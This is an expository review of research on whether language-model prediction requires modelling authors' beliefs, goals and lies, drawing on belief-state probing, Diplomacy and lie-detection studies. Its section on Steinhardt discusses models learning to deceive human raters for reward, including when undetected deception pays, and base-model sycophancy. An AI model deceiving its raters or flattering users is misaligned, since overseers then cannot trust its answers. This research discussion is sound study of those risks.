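Real models are not perfect, so we also need to know how far a predictor's probabilities can be from the true ones when its excess loss is small. One measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two predictors give to the same set of tokens. With only two outcomes, this is the difference in the probability of one of them. For the predictor that ignores the cue, the distance from the true probabilities is 0.038 on sincere reviews and 0.342 on paid ones, or 0.068 on average.

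Pinsker's inequality limits this distance for any single context. If the excess loss there is d nats, the distance is at most √(d/2). To extend this to a whole text, we average over contexts. The average of several square roots is never greater than the square root of the average, so a predictor with an average excess loss of e nats satisfies

average distance from the true probabilities ≤ √(e/2).

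For example, an excess loss of 0.02 nats guarantees an average distance of at most 0.1, and 0.005 nats guarantees at most 0.05.

Those figures are averages over all tokens, so a predictor could still be badly wrong about a rare kind of context. If that kind of context makes up a share f of the tokens, all of the excess loss could fall there, and the bound for those contexts becomes √(e/(2f)). With e at 0.005 nats and f at one in 1,000, the bound is about 1.6, which is useless because the distance cannot exceed 1. To guarantee an average distance of at most 0.05 on those tokens, the excess loss over the whole text could be at most 0.000005 nats.

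More precisely, a predictor is in the low-loss regime for a cue if its excess loss is below the loss added by ignoring that cue, averaged over all tokens. For the reviews, the threshold is 0.000056 bits per token, or 0.000039 nats. A predictor below this threshold must make some use of the cue, because every predictor that ignores it has a higher loss. The distance bound then limits how wrong the predictor's probabilities can be on the tokens where the cue matters.

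The threshold is extremely low. OpenAI's recent models have improved by about 0.156 nats per token a year on the company's own code, and at that rate they would improve by 0.000039 nats in about two hours. Because nobody knows the entropy of English, nobody can tell from a model's total loss whether it is that close to the minimum possible loss.

A model can learn a cue long before it enters this regime. Training rewards any improvement, so a model may learn an easy cue while still making much larger errors elsewhere. The regime marks only the point at which a predictor must use the cue. The threshold is higher for cues that matter more often, so a loss at which a model can ignore paid reviews may already require it to use grammar or topic. Whether many cues about authors matter often in real text depends on the text.

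### Belief states inside small transformers

Shai and colleagues tested whether training on prediction alone makes a transformer track a latent variable when the researchers know exactly what that variable is. They generated sequences with hidden Markov models, which are simple machines that move between hidden states and output a token with each move. An ideal observer sees only the tokens and keeps a probability for each hidden state, called a belief state. After each token, the observer updates it:

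new belief in state j ∝ Σ (old belief in state i) × p(this token and a move to j | state i),

where the sum runs over every state i. The observer then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The machines had three to five hidden states and a vocabulary of two or three tokens. The transformer had four layers and a context window of ten tokens, and it represented each position with 64 numbers, called activations. Its training data did not include the hidden states. After training, the researchers calculated the ideal belief for every possible input and used linear regression to look for it in the activations.

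One machine, Mess3, has three hidden states, so a belief about its current state is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The ideal beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The regression found a plane in the 64-dimensional activations where the points formed nearly the same fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

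With Mess3, however, anyone who knows the next-token probabilities can work out the belief, so the network might have been storing only its predictions. A second machine helped separate beliefs from predictions. It outputs two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same, and repeats. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction.

The geometry of these beliefs was present in all the layers combined, but not in any single layer. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the network closely matched the ideal distances (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network therefore represented distinctions that did not affect its prediction of the next token but would affect later predictions.

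This doesn't show that every good predictor must represent beliefs this way. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the same sequences perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Their own result is about what training tends to produce. The regression shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. They also note that natural language would need far more dimensions than a model has, so any belief state in a language model would have to be compressed.

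### Later experiments with several hidden causes

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) traces the geometry to a restricted form of belief updating that transformers can perform with attention, the operation that brings in information from earlier tokens.

Text usually has several hidden causes, such as its topic, its author's mood and its intended reader. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tokens that combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 10. The activations settled at about 11 dimensions, even in networks with room for all 242.

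The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made separate tracking less accurate than joint tracking. The networks still began with about ten dimensions and added more only later in training. Transformers therefore seem to be biased toward compact descriptions, even when they have spare capacity and a larger description would predict better. This supports the argument from compactness, but also means a partly trained model may miss distinctions that an ideal predictor would make.

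*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a social setting by using two artificial agents that react to each other's outputs. A small transformer that predicted the exchange represented a separate belief about each agent's hidden state, and linear regression recovered both beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced the network's belief about one agent with a belief taken from another sequence, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to the ideal result. This is evidence that the network used the beliefs to make its predictions.

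These agents are simple machines with a few internal states and no opinions about the world or each other. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process producing two streams of symbols can be described as two agents reacting to each other. Finding separate "agents" inside a model therefore doesn't prove that real agents produced the data.

Hiding one side of an exchange can increase the number of dimensions a predictor needs. In another of their experiments, an ideal observer needed eight dimensions when it saw both agents' outputs and about 22 when it saw only one agent's. The trained networks also used more dimensions when one agent's outputs were hidden, 27 on average compared with 16. Someone who overhears one end of a telephone call has a similar problem, because they must guess both what the other person said and how the speaker is reacting to it.

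### From artificial sequences to ordinary text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) hid a known variable in more realistic writing. While Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, wrote 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea altered its activations in one of eight ways at each token. The eight alterations were arranged in a ring, and after each token there was a 5% chance of switching to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the documents, without giving it any information about the alterations.

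A regression on the new model's activations identified the active alteration 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to the altered Gemma. The match with the ideal observer's beliefs was only moderate, with an R² of 0.49. A model trained on text in which the alteration could switch to any of the other seven had an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. The new model therefore tracked alterations mostly by their effect on the wording, and only a little by which one was likely to come next.

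The hidden variable contributed about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence at every token, so over 1,000 tokens it contributed more than a thousand times the 0.039 nats in the review example. Jerpelea's result shows that a small model can learn an unlabelled variable from prose, but not that it would learn one that matters as rarely as whether a review was paid for.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six existing language models without training them further. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Regression recovered the ideal beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and the hidden Markov model. Inserting a different belief generally moved the language models' predictions towards the ones that belief implied, while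 inserting random beliefs did not.

But in the four main examples, Qwen3.5-9B, the model Balcells and colleagues studied most closely, was only about as accurate as a predictor that is given the machine's statistics and the last 4 to 11 letters. They acknowledge that a shortcut based on recent letters could have achieved the same accuracy. Their case for belief states therefore rests on the activations and interventions rather than on the models' accuracy.

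Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody has a list of its latent variables. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of internal features that might represent a belief over three or more possibilities. Five of 13 candidate groups passed a test of whether the whole group predicted the next token better than its best single feature, compared with none of three randomly assembled groups.

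Only one of the five groups also did well when Levinson altered the model's activations to change what it wrote. That group seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Even this group beat its best single feature only in clear-cut cases, not in the mixed ones where a belief spread over several possibilities should help most.

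## When does prediction depend on an author's beliefs and goals?

Overlooking a rare cue about an author barely raises a model's loss. Some writers on AI argue that a good predictor still needs such cues, because once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common facts, the small improvements that remain come from understanding people and the world.

### What the last fractions of a bit contain

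Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) describes training as a series of ever smaller gains. An untrained model has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning vocabulary and punctuation brings it to between 3 and 4. At around 2 bits the model's sentences start to make sense, and each further reduction of a tenth of a bit takes longer.

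Language models learn to keep pronouns consistent relatively late in training. In Branwen's example, Janelle eats ice cream "because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that guesses between "he" and "she" at random loses one bit at that word, or 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Contradictions that take longer to appear, such as a character who is alive and then dead ten sentences later, add less than ten-thousandths of a bit per character by Branwen's estimate, although any reader would notice either mistake.

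Branwen estimated human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, more than 0.4 bits better than the models of the time, and thought this gap contained everything the models still got wrong. For example, a model might predict that ice cream will melt in a freezer, choose words that don't move an essay towards its conclusion, or lose track of a dozen people scheming against each other at dinner. Branwen compared these errors to the few decisions that can ruin a life. People handle most everyday actions equally well, so a small average improvement can matter a lot if it falls on the rare choices where people differ.

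The 0.7 figure lies within Shannon's range for the entropy of English, but it isn't a measured human loss. The best human groups scored about 1.2 to 1.3 bits. Models have matched people's prediction scores without mastering the things on Branwen's list. GPT-2, for example, matched the group vote on the podcast, though its writing was often incoherent. A model can make up for missing a character's motives by predicting names and set phrases better than people do. Branwen concludes that a model with human-level prediction must understand text. That is much more plausible under the essay's further condition that the model predicts every string as well as a person could.

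Branwen also worried that the subtle cases might be so rare that learning them would take more text than exists, or that a model might keep improving by absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. The reading-time studies partly support the second worry, since larger models had improved most on names and other content-heavy words. GPT-3's abilities persuaded Branwen that training on prediction works in practice, but they don't show how much of GPT-3's lower loss came from learning facts and how much from understanding people.

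### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that training on human text does not limit a model to being as clever as the people who wrote it. His example is a list that gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The writer can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a predictor is given 8633 first and has to work out that 89 comes next. This is harder than multiplying, and the gap in difficulty grows as the primes get longer.

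Predicting a person can also be harder than being that person. A predictor has to know someone well to say which error they will make, while the person only has to make it. Authors may also spend days on a text that a model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and different enough that he would be surprised if models ended up thinking as humans do.

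The primes example shows that training keeps rewarding improvement past the human level, but not how far a real model will get. An analogy from the discussion of the post is a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a program can win a third of its games by ignoring the encrypted move, which is unimpressive. The primes example also has little to do with minds, since a predictor could know everything about the list-maker's aims and still be unable to factor 8633.

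Predicting an author's mistakes involves modeling how the author thinks. A predictor can often reproduce systematic errors by following the reasoning that led to them. But another commenter pointed out that predicting random slips would take enormous computation for almost no gain.

Paul Christiano, who had suggested the method behind the comparison game, agreed in a comment that models are predictors and could in principle become much smarter than people. But Christiano thought the loss did not settle whether a model does its most useful thinking to work out what a person would say, or does it by generating the reasoning a person would write. Suppose we want to forecast how a news story will end. The model can predict the ending directly, or predict what a person would write while reasoning about the ending step by step. If the step-by-step version gives better forecasts, part of the model's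 ability comes from copying human reasoning.

Christiano expected each version to be better in some ways, because models have picked up knowledge about news stories that people lack. The distinction also matters for social modelling. A model may predict an angry customer's letter well by reproducing the steps the customer goes through, without representing that the customer is angry. Another model may infer the anger, work out its consequences and reach the same loss.

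A later review of Yudkowsky's post said the question had become academic by 2024 because companies no longer trained their models only to predict human text. That is a fair point about finished products, but it doesn't apply to base models.

### Inferring an author from a text

The argument that prediction involves modelling authors is clearest in Andreas (2022), *Language Models as Agent Models*. Andreas describes writing in three steps. An author has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I to communicate something, and produces a text U. The probability of a text is then

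p(U) = Σ p(B, D) × p(I | B, D) × p(U | I),

where the sum runs over all combinations of beliefs, desires and intentions. As with the paid reviews, the beginning of a text is evidence about its author, and so about what comes next.

Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". Grammar and general knowledge are enough to predict most of the likely next words. But if the next word is "sentient", predicting the rest of the sentence requires some idea of what else a person who thinks rutabagas are sentient would believe. Facts about rutabagas help little, and hardly any training text will express this belief.

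Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed the statements in set A, a third believed those in set B, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions. Each article consisted of ten statements by one unnamed author. Andreas trained an LSTM on 10,000 articles, then used a probe to read the type of author from the network's internal activity. At the fifth token, the probe was right 98% of the time.

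That is about as good as possible if each statement is one token and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. An author who believes everything then draws five statements in a row from the same set one time in 16, and looks like someone who believes only the statements in that set. Authors who believe everything write a third of the articles, so an ideal reader gets one article in 48 wrong and the other 98% right.

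Under the same assumptions, a predictor that ignores authors has to spread its probability over both sets. Knowing that the author believes only A lets it rule out half of the statements, which saves one bit per statement. Knowing that the author believes everything saves nothing, so knowing the author saves an average of two thirds of a bit per statement.

Real text gives much less information about an author's beliefs, because most tokens don't depend on them. Real models also keep track of authors less reliably. Andreas quotes a passage written by a version of GPT-3 in which the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then recalls that she always made it for them. Andreas claims only that models sometimes infer partial and approximate versions of an author's beliefs and goals.

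What people write depends on what is going on around them as well as on their beliefs and goals. A court reporter's next sentence, for example, depends on what the judge said that morning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) therefore argues that a very capable predictor must also model the world around an author. It expects diminishing returns, with a model representing the author's immediate surroundings in some detail and distant events only roughly. This seems right as a matter of efficiency, since distant events seldom change the next word. But the paper treats a model as inferring the hidden state of the world from a text, which one commenter thought was a very strong assumption.

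### Where a belief or goal changes the next word

An author's or character's belief affects the best prediction only at particular tokens. Suppose Maria's husband leaves a letter in the desk and goes out, and Maria moves it to the piano. When he comes back for it, the best prediction after "he walks straight to the" is "desk". A model that tracks only where the letter is would predict "piano". If he had watched her through the window, "piano" would be right. A model that has learned only that characters look in the original place would still predict "desk". A test therefore needs both versions of the story to distinguish a model that tracks the husband's belief from these two.

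In one of Andreas's examples, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. If Pat is a physicist, Pat predicts that "the bowling ball and the leaf" will fall at the same rate. If Pat has never seen the demonstration before, Pat predicts that the bowling ball will hit the ground first. The two texts diverge at the word after "ball". The laws of physics are the same in both, so a model has to use the information about Pat to predict that word.

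In an essay, the author's goal can matter most for prediction when the author concedes a point to the other side. After "Admittedly, school uniforms", a supporter of uniforms might write "cost", because the next paragraph can answer that objection. An opponent might write "save", as in saving time in the morning. But a model trained on many essays about uniforms may have learned which concessions go with which side, so a correct prediction doesn't prove that it represented the author's strategy.

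The wording of a bug report can depend on a user's mistaken belief about the program. Suppose a programming language numbers the items in a list from 0, but the user thinks it numbers them from 1. The user searches for the third item and reports, "Expected 3, got 2." A model can predict the 2 by computing the code's output, but to predict the 3 it has to infer the user's misunderstanding. If the user complained earlier that the search is "off by one," that might be enough evidence.

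In other cases, the circumstances of writing matter more than the writer's beliefs. After "Queuing for the new iPhone", the next number depends on the year of the post. The audience also matters, since somebody writing about the same woman might write "Anna" to a cousin but "my sister" to a colleague.

A model can predict most tokens without tracking the author's beliefs or goals. It can complete "The capital of Kenya is" from factual knowledge, the second half of a long word from spelling, and a standard copyright notice from memory. After "Preheat the", the next word is probably "oven". The writer has a goal, but practically everyone who writes those words has the same one, so tracking it wouldn't improve the prediction. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky imagines a person making up nonsense words. The next word depends entirely on the person's mind, but the previous words provide almost no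 information about what it will be.

### How much intentions are worth in Diplomacy

Some experiments have measured how much a model's loss falls when researchers give the model information about the author. One of the most direct comes from Cicero, Meta's program for playing the board game Diplomacy. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private messages and then move at the same time, so what someone writes often depends on a plan that only they know. After "Could you support me into", for example, the next token is the territory the sender wants to take.

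In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters on online games that contained almost 13 million messages. Given only the earlier messages, the model had a perplexity of 8.02. A version that also had information about the game, such as the positions on the board, scored 7.94. Adding the moves that the sender and recipient intended lowered this to 7.70. The game information reduced the loss by about 0.014 bits per token, and the intentions reduced it by another 0.044. Over a message of 20 tokens, the reduction from intentions is less than one bit.

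The players never recorded their intentions, so another model inferred their planned moves from the conversation, including the message that the dialogue model was about to predict. The supplied intentions could therefore reveal some of the message, and 0.044 bits probably overstates how much knowing the same moves in advance would improve prediction. On the other hand, "intentions" here covers only planned moves and leaves out other goals, such as winning someone's trust for later. The model that had only the messages could also infer some plans from them, so the result measures only what the supplied intentions added.

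These small improvements in prediction came with large differences in the quality of the messages. Two expert players, who were also authors of the paper, judged the messages each version wrote in 126 situations, without knowing which version had written which. The game information raised the share of messages that fitted the state of the game from 62% to 84%. The intentions raised the share that fitted the sender's plan from 83% to 93%, which is less surprising because the model had been told the plan. This is some of the best evidence for Branwen's view that a tiny difference in loss can separate text that makes sense from text that doesn't.

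### Goals and earlier posts

The improvement in prediction is much larger for people's messages to chatbots. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to write the user's side of a conversation, then tested it with and without a short description of what the user wanted. The description lowered perplexity from 5.60 to 4.33 (0.37 bits per token) on conversations from the collection the model was trained on, and from 14.92 to 7.42 (1.01 bits per token) on a different collection, PRISM.

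Most of this improvement may come from knowing the topic. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions after reading the whole conversation, and although Naous and colleagues told it to leave out details, a description of the user's goal still shows whether the user will ask about a visa or a poem. The model was also trained with descriptions, so it may have been at an unusual disadvantage without them. Versions trained without descriptions improved less when they received one.

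An author's earlier writing can also provide information about them. In *Human Language Modeling*, Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022) collected Facebook and Twitter posts by about 100,000 people and trained two models based on GPT-2. The first processed each post separately and had a perplexity of 48.51 on new authors. The second could also use the author's previous posts and had a perplexity of 26.11, which is equivalent to 0.89 fewer bits per token.

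This comparison doesn't separate the author's beliefs from much simpler information. Someone's earlier posts also show which football team they follow, how they spell and how many exclamation marks they use, and may hint at the date. A second test suggests that opinions were a small part of the gain. Soni and colleagues had the model classify tweets as for or against something, such as legal abortion or feminism. It scored 70.8 out of 100 without the author's earlier posts and 71.1 with them. But a tweet often makes its author's opinion clear by itself, so earlier posts might matter more for predicting an opinion the author has not yet expressed.

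Two older experiments found much smaller gains from adapting a model to each author. *Exploring the Value of Personalized Word Embeddings* (Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2020) gave words a separate numerical representation for each person. Combining these with general representations reduced perplexity by 4.7%, or about 0.07 bits. *Examination and Extension of Strategies for Improving Personalized Language Modeling via Interpolation* (Shao, Mantravadi and colleagues, 2020) combined a general model with a simple model of each Reddit user's writing. This reduced perplexity by an average of 5.2% per user, and more than 80% of users saw some benefit.

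| Text | Added information | Perplexity without and with it | Saving in bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diplomacy messages (Bakhtin and colleagues) | State of the game | 8.02 and 7.94 | 0.01 |
| Diplomacy messages (Bakhtin and colleagues) | Intended moves | 7.94 and 7.70 | 0.04 |
| Messages to chatbots (Naous and colleagues) | User's goal | 5.60 and 4.33 | 0.37 |
| Messages to chatbots, PRISM (Naous and colleagues) | User's goal | 14.92 and 7.42 | 1.01 |
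| Social media posts (Soni and colleagues) | Author's earlier posts | 48.51 and 26.11 | 0.89 |
| Reddit text (Shao and colleagues) | Model of the user's writing | 5.2% lower with it | 0.08 |

The models split text into tokens differently, so only large differences between the rows are informative. One large difference is that knowing a Diplomacy player's planned moves improves prediction far less than knowing a chatbot user's goal. This may be because the player's earlier messages already reveal the topic and much of the plan, whereas a chatbot user's first message has no context before it. None of these experiments covers stories, essays or bug reports.

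### Inferring a goal without being told

Telling a model an author's goal can give it information that isn't in the text, so even a perfect predictor would benefit. To measure how much a model gains by inferring people's goals itself, researchers have to keep the context the same and change only how the model uses it.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) had a model reason in writing before it predicted the next turn of an everyday conversation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen by rewarding reasoning that raised the probability it gave to the real reply. Its average log-probability on new conversations was −1.24, compared with −1.72 for a version trained to predict replies directly. If these are natural logarithms per token, as seems likely, the difference is about 0.69 bits per token.

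In one conversation, a child tells their mother about an illness. The model that reasoned before replying had the mother offer to call the doctor and stay at home, while the model that didn't had her suggest that the child go to the doctor. The real mother offered to take the child. Gandhi and colleagues think the reasoning helped the model recognize what a mother would want. But they didn't measure how much of the overall improvement in prediction came from such cases, and written reasoning also gives a model more computation for predicting topic and wording. When two people compared the models' replies with real ones, they preferred the model's reply 49.75% of the time with reasoning and 47.25% without, a small difference for 100 conversations.

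The experiment also included models trained to match the meaning of the real reply, as judged by another model. The judge rated their replies closer in meaning to the real ones after training, but they gave the exact words of the real replies a lower probability than the original model did. The drop was largest when the models reasoned first.

In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to make private notes while using a chatbot, explaining why they had sent a message or what they thought of a reply. When GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had access to the notes, the similarity between their predictions of users' next messages and the real messages rose from 21.6 to 30.6 on a scale of 100. The notes clearly helped, but the scores measure similarity of meaning and can't be converted into bits.

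The models were not very good at inferring the notes from the conversation. On a scale of 1 to 5 for similarity to what people had written, their guesses averaged 2.93 for users' reasons and 2.54 for users' reactions. Jin and colleagues explain that several reasons often fit the same conversation and that the right one may depend on something the user never mentioned, which would be a problem even for a perfect predictor.

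## When does prediction depend on recognising deception?

Some authors hide their goals. A liar writes something they don't believe, so a reader who takes the text at face value will be wrong about both the author and the facts. Even a very good predictor may not need to recognise a lie to predict the next few words, because the lie often has little effect on them. Much of its effect comes later, when somebody acts on it or finds out.

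### Predicting a lie, recognising it and telling one

Suppose again that Maria has hidden the letter and her husband asks whether there was any post. A model that gives a high probability to "No" has predicted a false answer. It could do this without representing that the answer is false, because characters who hide things usually deny it. To represent the lie, it would have to represent both that there was a letter and that her husband doesn't know about it. Predicting or representing a lie is different from deceiving someone, which a model would do if it misled the person using it.

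The loss at "No" depends only on how well the model predicted Maria's answer. Representing the lie might lower the loss on later text, such as when her husband finds the letter. The loss doesn't measure whether the model would mislead its own users.

Deception is broader than lying. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of the Diplomacy program Cicero, notes that some top players deceive others without saying anything untrue. Labelling each message as true or false therefore misses some deception. The paper also separates lies from broken commitments. A player who makes a sincere promise and later changes their mind hasn't lied, but a player who attacks an ally and then claims to have typed the wrong order has lied to cover up a broken commitment.

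### Does prediction teach models to deceive?

Steinhardt (2023) argues in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* that models are likely to become deceptive as they improve. The argument starts from the principle that models will probably eventually acquire any ability that would lower the training loss. More training text could help models better understand what people know and believe, which the models could then exploit.

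The principle is plausible, but we can't tell from it when a model will learn a given ability. Steinhardt accepts that the loss could level off before the model learns it, or that other abilities could lower the loss instead. If an ability lowers the loss very little, a model may learn it only after many others that lower it more.

It is also unclear how much a model can learn about deceiving people from ordinary text. Steinhardt thinks such text contains plenty of politeness, truth and flattery, but comparatively little about overt deception, such as working out which sources somebody is likely to check. This may underrate crime fiction, where characters often do this. Still, Steinhardt's prediction depends heavily on post-training, when a model can learn from human raters' feedback what the raters fail to notice.

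A model can know how people deceive without having a reason to deceive. Steinhardt defines deception as fooling a human supervisor instead of doing the task, because this earns at least as much reward. If raters give a good honest answer 6 out of 7, an undetected deceptive answer 6.5, and a detected one 1, deception earns more reward on average only if it goes undetected more than about 91% of the time. A model might therefore show no serious deception until it was already very good at it. Prediction training doesn't create this incentive, because it has no rater to fool.

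A prompt can still bring out what a model has learned. When Steinhardt prompted a version of GPT-3 to act as a manipulative person called Alice, it wrote a plan to talk Bob out of his bus fare with a story about needing to feed her family. This shows that the model had learned something about manipulation, but it was describing a manipulator, not manipulating Steinhardt.

Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's views back to them, is the harder case for this distinction. Steinhardt cites evidence that base models do this too, perhaps because people online often talk to those who agree with them. Agreement may be the best prediction of what comes next, but it would mislead a user who wanted an honest opinion.

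### How much a lie is worth

Suppose 5% of the messages in a negotiation are lies. Recording whether a message is a lie takes, on average,

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits.

Knowing which messages are lies can't save more than this. If it did, we could record whether each message was a lie, use that to compress the message, and store both in less space on average than the entropy of the messages, which is the smallest average size possible. For messages of 20 tokens, the most we could save is about 0.014 bits per token, a third of what Cicero's dialogue model gained from being given the intended moves.

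The actual saving is probably much smaller than 0.29 bits, because it reaches that figure only if the wording reveals every lie. A competent liar tries to write what an honest person would write, and if the imitation were perfect, recognising the lie would not improve prediction.

Information about the liar's plan can reduce surprisal more later in the text. Suppose Austria promises not to attack Italy, there is a 5% chance that this is a lie, and a lying Austria is equally likely to make any of four attacks. A predictor with only these odds gives each attack a probability of 1/80. If one of them happens, the surprisal at the word that names it is 6.3 bits, compared with zero for a predictor given Austria's plan. Having the plan reduces surprisal by an average of 0.39 bits across honest and dishonest promises.

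The total saving still can't exceed 0.39 bits, however many later messages mention the attack, because both predictors can read about the attack once it has happened. But this limit assumes that the predictor without inside information makes the best possible use of the text. A model that never connects the attack with the earlier promise may keep predicting friendly messages between Austria and Italy. Its loss would then be slightly higher on each later message between them, and the extra loss could add up to more than 0.39 bits.

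### Lies that come to light

A model can learn most about deception from text that eventually reveals the truth. If a detective novel has six equally plausible suspects, working out the murderer lowers the model's loss by 2.6 bits when the ending first names them. Over a novel of 100,000 tokens, this averages less than 0.00003 bits per token, though the explanation that follows will contain more words that depend on the solution. A model might also guess the murderer from genre conventions, without noticing which suspect's story is inconsistent.

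Games reveal lies more often. *UNIDECOR* (2023), a collection of data for studying deception, includes forum games of Mafia, in which some players hide their roles, and transcripts of *Box of Lies*, in which celebrities describe the contents of a box and may lie about it. When a transcript reveals a role or the contents of a box, a model that doubted the earlier claims has an advantage in predicting the text. In a fraud case, another document may reveal the lie. The Pile, a collection of training text, contains emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal. A model also trained on news reports about the scandal could use them to predict the emails better.

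If the text never reveals a lie, recognising it only helps the model predict how the lie affects the wording, and surface signs such as the exclamation marks in paid reviews may be enough for that. Training therefore rewards recognising lies most where the text exposes them. These lies may not be typical, since mystery writers have to leave clues that real fraudsters try to avoid leaving.

### How well people detect lies

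People are only slightly better than guessing at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no special training or equipment. They judged 54% of statements correctly, when guessing would usually have given 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe the statements. Judges did about as well with transcripts as with audio, with or without video, but worse with silent video.

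These judgements provide about 0.005 bits of information per statement, out of the 1 bit needed to settle whether it was true. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) considers two explanations for such poor results. People may look for the wrong signs, or lies may contain few signs to find.

Knowing whether a message is a lie saves exactly as many bits in predicting it as the message gives an ideal reader about whether it is a lie. If lies contain few signs of deception, then even a perfect predictor gains little from those signs at the moment of the lie. If people look for the wrong signs, a model could gain an advantage over them without understanding people any better, for example by counting adjectives.

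The judges in these studies were strangers to the speakers, and a typical statement lasted less than a minute. Diplomacy players talk for a whole game and know what everyone stands to gain. Denis Peskov and colleagues (2020) had players in 12 games mark which of their own messages were lies and which of the messages they received seemed false. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts 842 lies among the 17,289 messages, or 4.9%. Peskov and colleagues reported that a model using the conversation and the balance of power between players detected lies nearly as well as the players did. In the 2025 comparison, that model caught 17% of the lies, and 26% of the messages it flagged were lies. If the players were only slightly better, they missed most of the lies too.

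Believing people is a sensible policy when lies are this rare, because a player who trusted every message would be right 95% of the time. If that player gave each message a 5% chance of being a lie, rather than treating it as certainly true, their average loss when predicting whether it was a lie would be only 0.29 bits per message.

A human prediction score is therefore of little use as a comparison for words that depend on an undetected lie. A model could match people on those words while ignoring deception completely, and it might beat them with only a slightly better estimate of how often people lie. The score is much more useful when the text has already stated the facts, as with Maria's letter. A person who reads that she hid it will easily recognise that "No" is a lie, so a model that doesn't is missing something people understand.

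### How well models detect lies

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested several lie detectors on 1,000 of the Diplomacy messages, 80 of which were lies. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, the board position and the moves Cicero expected the sender to make, and asked it whether each message was deceptive. In a stricter version, the model compared the moves a player promised with those Cicero expected.

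The deception detector CTRL-D combines the wording of a message with three estimates from Cicero: how attractive the offer looks to the recipient, how much the recipient would lose if the sender broke the promise, and how much the sender would gain if the recipient believed it.

| Detector | Lies caught | Accusations that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct question | 55% | 9.5% |
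| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing moves | 6.5% | 15% |
| Peskov and colleagues' model | 17% | 26% |
| CTRL-D | 24% | 95% |

Llama's direct answers were almost useless for identifying lies. It called 45.5% of the messages lies. Random accusations at the same rate would have caught 45.5% of the lies, and 8% of those accusations would have been correct. Llama's answers provided about 0.002 bits of information per message, compared with 0.067 for CTRL-D. Identifying every lie in this sample would require 0.40 bits per message.

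CTRL-D's results suggest that a lie can be easier to recognise from what the liar stands to gain than from how it is worded. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal that it could turn into moves. But Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report how it would do without Cicero's estimates, and the 95% figure is based on only 20 accusations, 19 of them correct. On a larger collection of games, human reviewers checked the accusations against players' later moves and found that 73% were right.

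The evidence from other kinds of text is broader but not much more encouraging. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 classifiers from 25 years of research and estimated their average accuracy at 74.4% when half the statements are lies. People reach 54% unaided and about 70% when they score statements with a structured checklist. But if only 5% of statements were lies, as in Diplomacy, and a classifier was 74.4% accurate on both lies and truths, about 87% of the statements it labelled as lies would be true.

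Some of the 74.4% probably comes from cues unrelated to lying. A quarter of the reports used a set of hotel reviews, with real ones from TripAdvisor and fake ones from paid workers on Mechanical Turk. A classifier can separate these by learning how the two groups write. Classifiers were 4.7 percentage points less accurate when tested on a different dataset from the one they trained on, and some earlier studies found that accuracy fell to chance when the topic changed. Only 12% of reports used lies that the researchers could check against the facts.

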